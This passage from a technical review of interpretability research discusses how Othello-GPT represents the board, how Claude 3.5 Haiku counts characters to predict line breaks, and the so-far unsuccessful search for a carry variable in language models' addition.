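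*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compared the probes with a baseline that assigns each disc to the player who placed it, without accounting for captures. The baseline got 80% of squares right, and the linear colour probe only 74%. So that probe's score, though well above chance, gave no evidence that the model tracks captures. For the relative labels, the same kind of baseline reached 81% and the linear probe 99%, which is strong evidence that the model tracks them.

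### Not chosen, but easy to understand

The model's later steps seem to use the "mine" and "theirs" labels directly, although anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate them into colours and could call them an unfamiliar encoding of the ordinary board. An edit in the same direction turns a disc into "mine" whichever colour is about to move, whereas an edit towards "black" would have to reverse direction every turn. Some attention heads attend only to the current player's past moves and others only to the opponent's. The relative labels also make the rules shorter. A move is legal if it is on an empty square next to a line of "their" discs that ends in one of "mine". Colour labels would require separate rules for black and white.

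Nanda and colleagues conclude that probing risks "projecting our preconceptions". They add in a footnote that the relative labels make perfect sense in hindsight, given the game's symmetry. People had not chosen this variable, but they understood it easily. It takes one sentence to explain, and Othello players already think in these terms when looking for a move.

Othello-GPT is a clear example of a model using a variable that researchers had not chosen to test for, but it is no evidence that models use variables people cannot understand. Researchers can find an overlooked variable through a better search or a luckier guess. A variable nobody could understand would still be a problem after it was found, because people could measure and edit it but would have no short description from which to predict its effects.

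Nanda's search started from individual neurons rather than a better list of concepts. On odd-numbered moves, one neuron responded to a white disc on one square and a black disc on the next, and on even-numbered moves it responded to the reverse. These are the same pattern if the discs are labelled "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white.

Linear probes in the same study could also read a second variable, which discs the latest move had captured, with an F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) of up to 97%. Subtracting the "captured" direction for a square reduced the errors against the edited board from 1.69 to 0.49, so this variable has some causal effect too. Nanda and colleagues call it an unexpected encoding, yet it is as easy to explain as "mine" and "theirs". Such examples may make models' variables seem easier to understand than they usually are,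 since researchers are more likely to recognise and publish variables they can describe.

### One board or many local rules

The 2023 results settled how to read the board, and later studies have mostly examined how the model computes the board and how much it relies on the result. Othello-GPT has to work out most of the board in parallel. It can't replay the game move by move, as a person would, because each step would need the result of the one before, and eight layers are too few for up to 60 moves.

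Many of OthelloGPT's neurons seem to follow local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one from earlier work. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, this neuron pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule is approximate because it doesn't depend on whose discs were on B4 and C4, so other parts of the network must correct its errors.

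Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically by fitting a small decision tree to each neuron. The trees used three kinds of input: whether each square was mine, theirs or empty, what the latest move was, and which discs were captured. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The researchers didn't try black and white as inputs, so this is not a further test of the relative labels.

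They then zeroed the neurons whose rules matched one way of making a move legal. For squares outside the centre, the move's probability fell by an average of 0.062 when it was legal in that way, and by 0.031 when it was legal in a different way. It dropped below a hundredth of its original value in 7.7% of the first set of cases and 0.8% of the second. The rules evidently affect the model's predictions, but the model usually has other support for the same move.

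Many local rules can together produce one systematic result, as with the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found in arithmetic, and there is good evidence that in Othello models they produce a representation of the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tested whether Othello models treat different move sequences alike when they lead to the same position. The model trained on random games did well, and it kept producing nearly perfect games after unexpected detours. A version trained on championship games failed immediately. Its training data contained at most about 140,000 games, all played to win, so the quality of a model's board representation may depend heavily on its training data. *MetaOthello* (2026) found that linear probes for the relative labels also work in models trained on altered rules or on a mixture of two games.

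The squares may also share a common structure. A standard linear probe has 192 separate directions, three for each of the 64 squares. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, replaced these with one vector u for each square and one vector v for each of the three labels. The score for a label on a square is

score = uᵀ B v

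where B is a matrix that the probe computes linearly from the activations. This probe was 99% accurate with 57.5% of the parameters, and the ordinary linear probes could be largely rebuilt from it. Two dimensions were enough for the labels, one separating empty from occupied squares and the other "mine" from "theirs". Edits based on this structure left almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once. But edits with the ordinary directions worked about as well, so the experiment does not show that the model itself relies on the shared structure.

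The model's internal board is less important late in the game. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. When few squares are empty, most of them are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Editing the internal board still worked in late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors against 1.99 without an edit, so the model seems to use both the board and a simpler rule. The model is also least reliable late in the game. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves stays low for most of the game but reaches 7.1% by move 58.

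*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) describes this combination as a world model that explains only part of the system's behaviour. A different kind of test suggests that this part may be fairly small when a model has to learn something new. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues gave each board position a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned their own Othello models on a few examples, and looked at how the models labelled other games. A model that relied on the board should give the same label to games that reach the same position, and should not systematically group different positions together. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their transformer scored 0.70 for the first property and 0.62 for the second, compared with 0.71 and 0.84 for an untrained copy.

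This test checks only whether two positions are the same, so it does not depend on whether the researcher thinks in colours or in relative labels. Vafa and colleagues found that the models tended to group together positions with the same legal moves. When they fine-tuned another type of network, Mamba, to output the whole board, the boards it produced often had wrong squares but the same legal moves as the true board. These results are compatible with the 99.6% accuracy of the linear probes. A probe trained on many games can find the full board in the activations, while a model that learns a new task from a few examples may rely on whatever its original training made most prominent, in this case the list of legal moves.

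## Counting characters in a line in Claude 3.5 Haiku

It is harder to guess what a model needs to track in ordinary text than in Othello, where researchers knew that Othello-GPT had to keep track of a board. Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of limited width, so a model predicting such text has to predict where each line ends. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

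Suppose lines can have at most 50 characters, and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". That is 42 characters, which leaves room for 8. The next word is "aluminum", which needs 9 with the space before it, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which fits.

A person can see how much room is left on a line, but the model receives only tokens, which don't come with their lengths, and nothing in the text states the line width. The model has to infer the width from earlier lines, count the characters on the current line, subtract to find the room left, and compare that with the length of the next word. Gurnee and colleagues tested Haiku on prose with line widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, it predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability.

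### From token lengths to a count

The model's embeddings contain information about the length of each token, but attention takes weighted averages, and a count needs a sum. In a simplified version that Gurnee and colleagues describe, a head gives each token since the last line break the same small share of attention, α, and gives the rest to the newline token. The newline contributes nothing, and each token contributes its length ℓ along a fixed direction v:

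output = α(ℓ_1 + ℓ_2 + … + ℓ_j) v

With α = 0.05, tokens of 4, 6 and 5 characters give an output of 0.75v, and another 5-character token raises it to 1.0v, so the output is proportional to the total number of characters.

The real heads are less exact. For about four tokens after the newline, one head in the first layer attends only to the newline and pushes the estimate towards 5 to 20 characters. Once it stops attending to the newline, its estimate starts at 40, since the line must by then have about eight tokens of about five characters each. The head lowers this estimate if the recent tokens are short and raises it if they are long. Other heads do much the same at different distances from the newline. Five heads in the first layer together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads in the first two layers reach 0.97. Attention affects the count about four times as much as the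 MLPs do.

### Ten features along one curve

After the second layer, a linear probe can predict the count from the activations with an R² of 0.985, but the activations vary with the count along more than one direction. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged them separately for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve. Six dimensions captured 95% of its variation, and in the first three it looked like a helix, as the representation of numbers does in GPT-J.

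Gurnee and colleagues had first noticed the count in a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with a dictionary of 10 million features. Ten of these features respond to the count, each over its own range, and the ranges widen as the count rises. In the example above, two features are active on the word "called", one for about 35 to 55 characters and the other for about 45 to 65. Their relative strengths indicate where the count lies between them. The ten features can closely reconstruct the curve for all 150 counts. They compare the features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at a particular location.

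The estimate is blurry. Probes that try to name the exact count have a typical error of 5 characters.

### Why the curve has ripples

A transformer rescales the residual stream before each block reads it, so large values can't lie much further out than small ones. An invented comparison shows how far apart neighbouring counts can be if all 150 have to lie within a distance of 1 from the origin.

| Arrangement | Dimensions | Distance between neighbours |
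|---|---|---|
| Straight line from −1 to 1 | 1 | 0.013 |
| One circle | 2 | 0.042 |
| Two circles, one turning once and the other five times | 4 | 0.151 |
| A separate direction for each count | 150 | 1.414 |

The two circles place each count at (cos θ, sin θ, cos 5θ, sin 5θ)/√2, where θ grows by 2.4° per character. They separate neighbouring counts about 11 times better than the line does, with only three more dimensions. But the faster circle returns to the same position every 30 characters. The similarity of two counts is (cos Δθ + cos 5Δθ)/2, where Δθ is the difference between their angles. It falls to −0.10 for counts 15 characters apart, then rises to 0.65 for counts 30 apart.

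Haiku's curve has the same ripples. The representations of neighbouring counts are similar, those of counts further apart have negative similarity, and at still greater distances the similarity becomes positive again. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing. An ideal arrangement, in which each count resembles only its neighbours, would need many dimensions. The best approximation in a few dimensions keeps only the strongest Fourier waves, and dropping the others causes the ringing. Fourier waves also describe Haiku's actual curve nearly as well as the same number of principal components.

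This argument shows that a rippled curve would be a good solution, but it doesn't show that Haiku learned it for that reason. Some evidence from another counting task suggests that crowding matters. Bai and Mehrotra, in *Count Me If You Can*, studied two models with about 30 billion parameters and found that neighbouring high counts were 3 to 6 times closer together than neighbouring low ones. The models made mistakes on the high counts, even though a linear probe could still read them.

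The picture of a helix is weak evidence by itself. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) warns neuroscientists that simple patterns found by principal component analysis can mislead. The method tends to turn any smoothly changing series of activations into waves, as it did with the month vectors that Karkada and colleagues studied.

### Turning one curve to meet another

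At each newline token, Haiku stores the width of the line that just ended, and these widths lie on a second curve. An attention head can compare this width with the current character count. It scores an earlier token by taking the dot product of a query vector computed from the current token and a key vector computed from the earlier one.

If the count i and the width k each lay on a straight line through the origin, this score would be proportional to i × k. It would grow whenever either number grew, with no peak when they were close. With curves, the head's weights can slide one along the other, so that count i points in the same direction as width i + ε. On a single circle, the score would be

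score = cos(w(i + ε − k))

The match between the character count and the line width is strongest when exactly ε characters remain. With ε = 8, a count of 42 matches a width of 50, and a count of 92 matches a width of 100, so one head can handle any width.

Gurnee and colleagues found such "boundary heads" by passing the directions for counts and widths through the heads' weights. In the residual stream, the directions for a count and a width are most similar when the two are equal, but even then their similarity is only about 0.25. After one boundary head's weights transform them, each count best matches a slightly larger width, with a similarity close to 1. A random head from the same layer produced almost no pattern. Because this evidence comes from the weights, it shows how the model can compute the difference between a count and a width.

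One boundary head would not be enough to distinguish how many characters are left in the line. Haiku has several sets of about three, each with a different offset. In one set, the first head's output changes most between 0 and 10 characters left and between 15 and 20, the second's between 10 and 20, and the third's between 5 and 15. The first head's output is about the same with 5 characters left as with 17, but the sum of the three outputs distinguishes all these distances. The sums lie on a curve, and two dimensions capture 92% of their variation.

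### Whether the next word fits

The model still has to compare the remaining space, r, with the length of the next word, ℓ, and break the line if ℓ is greater than r. About 90% of the way through the model, the two quantities lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so adding their vectors gives roughly a point (r, ℓ) on a plane. The straight line ℓ = r separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. If both quantities used the same direction, the model would only have their total, so it couldn't distinguish 8 characters left and 9 needed from 9 left and 8 needed.

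Gurnee and colleagues derived a flat boundary from the average activations and tested it on real text. Given one position where the line should break and one where it shouldn't, the boundary ranks them correctly 91% of the time. Some errors arise because Haiku can't always predict the next word. Their account also doesn't explain how the model handles words of several tokens, or several plausible next words of different lengths.

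### Changing the count

To test whether Haiku uses the count, the researchers changed it in the aluminum example. They replaced the activation a with

a − μ_42 + μ_c

where μ_c is the average activation for a count of c. They did this in three neighbouring early layers, at the last two tokens. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Deleting those dimensions greatly increased the model's loss when the next token was a newline, but had little effect otherwise. The same two tests gave similar results for the two dimensions that hold the remaining space. Both quantities are therefore causal variables in this task, with effects largely specific to line breaks.

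These edits used only the averages for whole counts, so they don't test whether the points in between mean anything. The ring of weekdays did badly on that test. The count is a better candidate for a continuous scale than the weekdays are, because the model's representations of neighbouring counts overlap and the boundary heads shift the whole curve by a fixed amount.

Gurnee and colleagues also used the mechanism to predict a mistake the model would make. Some of the counting heads, which normally look back to the previous newline, also attend to "@@", a marker in listings of code changes where a count might reasonably restart. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the line length, the heads attended to it, and the insertion disrupted the model's prediction of a line break, which had originally been 79% likely.

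The researchers then tried 180 different pairs of characters. Most had a moderate effect, and a newline usually remained the most likely token. The few pairs that disrupted the prediction much more were mostly symbols from computer code, and many of them also drew the heads' attention away from the newline. A correct prediction about an unusual error is good support for the account, because the researchers had not used such errors to build it.

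### Features or geometry

Gurnee and colleagues describe the model's estimate of the character count both as a pattern of activity across ten features and as a position on a curve.

An automatic method found the features, but they break simple operations into many pieces. The turn that a boundary head makes is a single operation on the curve, but in terms of features it becomes a long list of interactions between count features and width features. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "complexity tax". To draw the curve, however, researchers must already know the variable, because they have to average the activations for each of its values.

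Averaging also hides other influences on the representation. For counts of roughly 20 to 45, the dictionary has three features. One is active at every line width, another mainly on wide lines, and the third mainly near the edge. A curve of averages merges them. There was no suitable curve for the choice of the word "aluminum", so the researchers relied on features alone.

The division into ten ranges might be an artifact of the method. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud et al., 2025) describes conditions in which an autoencoder uses so many dictionary entries to represent curves that it learns far fewer features than it has entries. Gurnee and colleagues think this doesn't happen here, because dictionaries of three different sizes divided the counts in much the same way.

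That regularity may be unusual. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that autoencoders often represent a curve with a fragmented mixture of specialised and redundant entries. A single entry may then make little sense by itself, and steering along it can push the activations off the curve.

### The curve in open models

Outside researchers can't inspect Haiku's weights, so it matters whether the result holds in models anyone can download. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and looked for the same curve in these models.

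| Model | Line breaks predicted correctly | Best R² of a linear probe | Variation in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12% to 20%, depending on size | 0.36 (layer 6) | 78.8% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.72 (layer 6) | 97.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 0.85 (layer 5) | 95.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 0.87 (layer 11) | 93.9% |

The stronger models do have a smooth curve ordered by count. Their curves differ from Haiku's: three dimensions hold nearly all the variation, while Haiku's curve needed six to reach 95%, and the count is easiest to read in later layers, never in the first two. Size alone doesn't explain which models can do the task, since Pythia-410m does far better than GPT-2 XL, which has more than three times as many parameters. Sinii and Balagansky attribute the gap mainly to training data.

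This study relied on probes and plots. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, added causal tests on Llama 3.1 8B. They deleted the three main dimensions of the curve at layer 5 and measured how far the model's first predicted line break was from the right place. At a line width of 150, the average error rose from 7.6 to 22.5 characters. Deleting three random dimensions had no such effect.

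The evidence that the curve has to be a helix is much weaker. Sinii and Balagansky had fitted a period of about 155 characters, close to the line width in their test, to three of the models. When Todd and colleagues extended the lines to 300 characters, Llama's curve did not make a second turn in the three dimensions they examined, and the fit to an ideal helix fell from an R² of 0.69 to 0.18. The period of 155 may therefore reflect the range of counts the researchers chose more than a repeating code like the circle of period 10 for numbers.

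Todd and colleagues also trained Llama to bring its curve closer to an ideal helix, without training it on correct line breaks. The model's average error over all widths fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the task. But training the model to make the count easier to read along one direction worked almost as well, with an error of 7.9. Copying the improved helix into the original model lowered the error only to 12.9. A clearer count seems to improve the model's line breaks, but most of the benefit doesn't depend on the helix's exact shape, and some of it comes from changes outside the helix.

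Neither study looked for boundary heads. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) found very similar heads in Llama 3.1 70B, although two of the three had also worked on the Haiku study. They asked the model to write sentences with a given number of words and found three heads in layer 18 whose combined output grows as the end of the sentence approaches. On random strings of equal length, the heads' queries and keys lie on matching curves, with the same ringing as in Haiku.

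In the same setting, the model seems to store the length of each string at the mark that closes it. When the researchers replaced the activations at these marks with those from shorter strings, the model predicted that the next string would end close to the shorter length. A search through ordinary text suggested that the heads also respond near the end of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells.

### A plain name that few would have listed

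Few people would have listed "characters since the last line break" or "characters remaining" as variables to look for in a language model, though both are easy to understand. Gurnee and colleagues at first tried to explain the line breaks with probes and patching alone, and made little progress. They didn't know to separate the current count from the line width, or that the width would be stored only at newlines. They used some probes to look for quantities that Haiku doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width.

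The researchers used the dictionary features to find the right variables, though not immediately. Dozens of features seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and the researchers could tell their roles apart only by testing them on artificially wrapped text.

"Characters" may be too narrow a name for what the heads measure, even if it fits this task. Dunefsky and colleagues compared how Llama 3.1 70B stores a target length for sentences, random strings and DNA sequences. The codes matched closely once the researchers multiplied the lengths by a constant, as in converting miles to kilometres. The heads may therefore work with a general measure of length that has no fixed unit.

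Haiku's encoding of the character count is less familiar than the count itself. Haiku stores the count as an approximate position on a curve, usually accurate to within several characters, and finds the remaining space by rotating that curve relative to another. A computer program would store a count of 42 as an exact integer and subtract it from a line width of 50.

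## The search for a carry variable in two-digit addition

Unlike the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the carry is a variable almost anyone would think to look for when a model adds 17 and 25, but nobody has convincingly shown one in a large pretrained model. The most systematic search is part of MIB, a benchmark by Mueller and colleagues that compares methods for locating the carry in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

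MIB supplies the prompts and the causal model. Each prompt is a request for the sum of two numbers of up to two digits, in one of six wordings such as "What is the sum of 13 and 25?". The causal model is the schoolbook procedure, which determines the carry from the units digits and adds it to the tens digits.

A method has to identify the activations that hold the carry, and the benchmark then swaps them between prompts. When the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, replaces the carry of 1 in 17 + 25, the model should answer 32. An answer of 42 would mean that the swap had no effect, 77 that it copied the whole sum, and 72 that it copied only the tens digit.

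Half of the pairs of addition problems are random. Mueller and colleagues designed the other half so that the carry always differs but the tens digits of the inputs stay the same, as with 17 + 75 and 11 + 71. A patch that did nothing would pass about half of the random pairs and none of the designed ones, so it would score about 25% overall.

The table gives the mean interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) over layers, in per cent, with the best layer's IIA in brackets.

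| Method | What it swaps | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | A trained subspace of 16 dimensions | 54 (65) | 31 (35) |
| Masked neurons | Selected entries of the residual stream | 47 (58) | 33 (43) |
| Masked principal components | Selected directions of greatest variation | 37 (56) | 32 (44) |
| Masked SAE features | Selected dictionary entries | 38 (55) | 32 (44) |
| Full vector | The whole residual stream at one token | 35 (45) | 29 (35) |

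Mueller and colleagues describe Gemma's results as chance and Llama's as showing only faint signs of success. They think Llama scores higher because it has a single token for each number, whereas Gemma splits numbers into digits. Poor methods probably don't fully explain the low scores, because in the same benchmark DAS reached 91% at its best layer in Llama when used to find the position of the right option in a multiple-choice question.

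### The tens digit in place of the carry

Even the faint signs in Llama may have nothing to do with a carry. In the designed pair above, 17 + 75 is 92 and 11 + 71 is 82. Replacing the first sum's carry with the second's, which is 0, should give 1 + 7 + 0 = 8 for the tens and 2 for the units, or 82. But 82 is also the answer to the second sum, so a patch that copied the tens digit or the whole answer would pass this test too.

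On the designed pairs, DAS seemed to find the carry at the last token in Llama's middle layers. Mueller and colleagues warn in their appendix that it probably found the tens digit of the answer, which is perfectly correlated with the carry in those pairs. On the random pairs, where the two are not perfectly correlated, they report "a total failure".

By a rough calculation, a subspace that held only the tens part of the answer would score about 55% on average. It would pass nearly all the designed pairs, such as 17 + 75 and 11 + 71, and up to a tenth of the random pairs by coincidence. Even the 65% at the best layer doesn't require a carry, because a method that passed every designed pair would need only 30% of the random pairs to reach that score. A patch with no effect would pass more of the random pairs than that.

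The researchers offer two explanations for the low scores. The models may have no carry variable, or they may store it in a non-linear way that the tested methods can't isolate. The researchers hope that more complex methods will do better, and write that beating the baselines "will require genuine progress".

### Turning 42 into 32

The first explanation is easier to assess with an idealised model. Suppose that after some layer the model stores only the sum, on circles of period 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Feucht and colleagues found these periods in Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the position that the answers 42, 32 and 77 would each need on every circle.

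| Period | 42 | 32 | 77 | Turn needed from 42 to 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 180° | None |
| 5 | 144° | 144° | 144° | None |
| 10 | 72° | 72° | 252° | None |
| 20 | 36° | 216° | 306° | 180° |
| 50 | 302.4° | 230.4° | 194.4° | −72° |
| 100 | 151.2° | 115.2° | 277.2° | −36° |

Changing the answer from 42 to 32 would leave the three short circles where they are, because both numbers have the same last digit, but all three long circles would have to move. The patch can only use positions from 30 + 47, which this model stores as 77. Whichever circles a researcher copies, each long circle therefore ends up in its position for 42 or 77, neither of which is its position for 32. If all circles had the same weight, copying just the long circles would give 72 and 82 equal scores.

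DAS can also swap directions that cut across several circles, but that doesn't help. Both 30 + 47 and 38 + 39 equal 77, but only the second has a carry. A patch into 17 + 25 should change the answer from 42 to 32 if it comes from 30 + 47, and leave it at 42 if it comes from 38 + 39. In a model that stores only the sum, the activations are the same in both cases, so no patch, linear or not, could pass both tests, even though the model adds perfectly.

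A probe might still seem to find a carry in this model, because the last digit of the sum partly predicts the carry. If all digits are equally likely, a sum ending in 9 never has a carry from the units, and a sum ending in 0 has one nine times out of ten. Guessing the carry from the last digit of the sum is right 75% of the time.

Suppose instead that the model still stores the two inputs separately. The activations then determine the carry, because they contain both units digits. Copying circles from 30 and 47 onto 17 and 25 still fails, since the possible totals on each circle are those of 42, 55, 64 and 77, and none of these matches 32 on the long circles. To succeed, a patch would have to detect whether the units digits add up to ten or more, and then turn the long circles by the angles in the table. It would get 32 every time, but the patch itself would be computing the carry, which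 the model might never do.

### A more flexible search

Testing the second explanation, a non-linear encoding, requires methods that can find non-linear patterns. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used MIB. One team entered the part on causal variables with two extensions of DAS. One extension passed the activations through a small neural network during training. The other, simpler one used only a non-linear function that squashes large values.

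The simpler method scored 53 (65) on the carry in Llama, compared with 54 (65) for ordinary DAS, although it raised Llama's scores for attributes such as a city's country by 9 to 12 points. This is mild evidence against Llama having a carry variable that DAS narrowly misses. It is little evidence for or against more complicated encodings, because the more flexible of the two methods has no score for the carry.

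Even a higher score from that method would have been hard to interpret. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods can also appear to find variables that the model doesn't have.

### Parasite features

Even a linear method can find variables that the model doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this first with a false rule of grammar, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "The woman next to the counter are". No competent model of English follows this rule. The researchers nevertheless trained a linear map on the language model Pythia 1B such that swapping the subject's gender changed whether the model favoured singular or plural verbs.

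They call the result a parasite feature. It combines two directions in the model's activations that the model itself does not connect:

- A discriminative direction separates two groups of prompts, here those with masculine and feminine subjects.
- A steering direction changes the output when the activations move along it, here from singular to plural verbs.

The map uses the difference between two prompts along the discriminative direction to push the activations along the steering direction. For a one-dimensional swap, the patched activation is

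h = h_o + [r · (h_c − h_o)] w

with h_o and h_c as in the formula for DAS. The patch reads along r and writes along w.

An invented example shows how this could produce an apparent carry variable. Suppose the activations contain a coordinate p that is 1 for sums with a carry and −1 for other sums, and that no later layer uses p. Each unit of a second coordinate, q, raises the answer by one. Let r read p, and let w consist of one unit of p and five units of q. When a researcher patches from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25, the difference in p is −2, so q falls by 10 and the answer falls from 42 to 32. If both prompts have a carry, the difference is zero and nothing changes. The patch therefore passes every test for a carry variable, on both random and designed pairs, even though the model never uses one.

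Ordinary DAS limits this trick because r and w must be the same direction. In the example, the difference of 2 in p could then move q by at most 1. Sutter and colleagues prove that with more general linear maps, a parasite feature exists whenever the two groups of prompts are compact enough and far enough apart, relative to the push needed to change the output. They also prove that ordinary DAS can find parasite features, but only under stricter conditions.

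### The carry as a parasite

Sutter and colleagues then looked for MIB's carry in Llama 3.1 8B. They used a map only slightly more flexible than DAS's. It rotates the whole activation vector, applies a linear transformation to two of the rotated coordinates, and swaps one of them. They trained it at the last token on 34,400 pairs of sums. Ordinary DAS failed to align the carry, but the new map controlled the tens digit well in many layers, and best in layer 20.

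This seemed to be the progress that Mueller and colleagues had hoped for. Whether the feature is parasitic depends on whether the model connects the two directions. Sutter and colleagues admit that they use the term "causally independent" informally. In the example with gender and verbs, grammar determines whether the two are independent. But schoolbook addition connects a carry with a change of 10 in the answer, so for this task the evidence of independence has to come from experiments.

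In their most informative experiment, the researchers moved prompts to points across the plane of the two coordinates and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with and without a carry formed separate groups along one diagonal, but the answer rose or fell by 10 when prompts were moved along the other. Both groups lay in a region where the answer did not change. Moving a sum with a carry to where sums without one normally lie therefore had no effect, although it should have lowered the answer by 10 if the model read its carry from these coordinates. For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of map on subject-verb agreement in Pythia. In that case, the singular and plural prompts did lie in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

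They also deleted the two coordinates. Llama's accuracy on two-digit addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting two random dimensions left it at 99.1%. If Llama relied on these coordinates for its carry, it should have gotten many more sums wrong. The researchers note that other parts of a model can compensate for a deletion, so this is strong evidence, but not proof, that Llama doesn't rely on them for its carry.

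A third experiment kept the same carry labels but trained the map to change the answer by a number other than 10. For instance, a swap that removed a carry might have to lower the answer by 7, which makes no sense in any method of addition. For every number from 1 to 9, the map succeeded in at least 96.6% of swaps. A high score for 10 is therefore no evidence of a carry, since the same procedure succeeds for numbers that have nothing to do with carrying. Sutter and colleagues also take the result as a sign that the version with 10 is parasitic, but this doesn't quite follow, because a map could also connect a genuine carry direction to an unrelated change in the answer.

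The layer is another reason for doubt. Feucht and colleagues could already swap this model's answers to plain sums just after the layer 18 MLP. If the prompts in this experiment behave similarly, most of the addition is done by layer 20. Changing a carry there would no longer affect the result if the model had already used it, but shifting the finished answer would.

Testing on new prompts, the usual check for overfitting, doesn't expose a parasite feature. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained a map on short reviews so that a review's topic, food or entertainment, controlled whether Llama called the sentiment positive or negative. On reviews with nouns and adjectives not in the training set, changing the topic still made the intended label 37 times more probable relative to the other one. The connection carries over to new words because the model's activations do separate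 the topics and can be pushed towards either label, even though only the map links topic to label.

None of this proves that Llama has no carry, since, as Sutter and colleagues note, the model could represent one non-linearly. Finding such a carry requires more flexible methods, but these are also more likely to detect a carry that isn't there.

### A carry that probes can read but patches can't change

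Language models often write out their working when they add longer numbers, so the carry may appear in the text as well as in the activations. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) looked for it in both places, using Olmo 3 7B Instruct, which has public checkpoints from each stage of its post-training. Dalton had the model add two-, four- and six-digit numbers, and compared an early checkpoint, after training on example answers, with the final one, after reinforcement learning.

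Linear probes could read the carries into and out of each column from the activations, about equally well at both checkpoints. But steering along the probes' directions did not change the carry in the intended way. Dalton next tried a version of DAS that learns how much of the activation to swap, using pairs of sums with opposite carries into one column. Dalton chose the pairs so that changing the carry should alter only one digit of the answer. A test counted as a success only if the model produced the complete expected answer.

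DAS succeeded in one of 64 test pairs (1.6%) at the early checkpoint and eight (12.5%) at the final one. Directly replacing the layer 27 activations of the eight tokens before the column's calculation succeeded in none of 64 pairs. These figures aren't comparable with MIB's, because a patch that does nothing scores zero on this test and about 25% on MIB's.

Dalton leaves several explanations open for the failed interventions. The carry could be spread over many places or stored non-linearly. Equally, the search may have looked in the wrong places, the subspace may have been poorly trained, or the model may not have a carry of this kind. The paper also says that interventions that work may exist, and that the same methods might find them under other settings. All of these remain possible because the main patching test covered only one layer and one span of text.

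Dalton also points out that most earlier studies of arithmetic circuits left out sums with carries, and that none had found a representation that changes a digit and updates the carry correctly. Baeumel and colleagues did include carries in one experiment, where swapping the units neurons tended to change the last digit without adjusting the tens.

The written carry seems to matter more. Dalton blocked the model's attention to parts of its written working as it continued the calculation. Blocking only the statement that applied a carry, such as "2 + 4 + 1 (carry)", changed the relevant digit about as often as blocking a random statement. At the final checkpoint, blocking both that statement and the one that produced the carry was significantly more disruptive than blocking a random pair. The model could presumably recover the carry from either statement alone. However, blocking both also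 disturbed other digits and sometimes kept the model from finishing, so the missing carry may not explain the whole effect.

### Networks that do learn a carry

Small networks trained only on arithmetic provide the best evidence that a transformer can compute a carry internally. The clearest case in these sources concerns multiplication. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* describes transformers with six layers and 4.8 million parameters that multiply two four-digit numbers without writing any working. In long multiplication, each column of the answer depends on a sum of digit products, S, and on the carry from the column to its right, γ:

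digit = (S + γ) mod 10

next carry = (S + γ) divided by 10, rounded down

The carry in this multiplication task can be as large as 30, whereas in two-digit addition it is only 0 or 1. The best of three networks trained with a space between digits got 89% of products exactly right, while a network trained without spaces got 1%. The researchers suggest that the space helps by giving the network a position where it can prepare the next digit without also having to represent the last one.

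At these spaces, the activations for one column lay on a ring, ordered by the size of the carry. To test whether the network used the ring, the researchers patched between products with the same or nearly the same S in the chosen column but different carries. For the thousands digit, replacing the activation at the preceding space after the third layer changed the digit as predicted in 46% of cases, rising to 67% after the fourth layer and 84% after the fifth. In another test with several carry sizes, the digit changed by the right amount at least 95% of the time. The same patch worked only partly in the next three columns. In at least one of them, the carry first appeared at the space before a neighbouring digit and later moved to its own space.

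Like MIB's designed pairs, these swaps can't show whether the network stores the carry or the total. Suppose S is 47 and the carry is 10, so the total is 57 and the digit is 7. Swapping in a carry of 5 would make the total 52 and the digit 2. Swapping in the other product's total would also give 2, because S is the same in both products. The researchers acknowledge that the position may hold the total rather than the carry, and that pairs with different last digits of S would separate the two. Either way, the network has to add in something from the columns to the right, so it must represent the carry's contribution somewhere.

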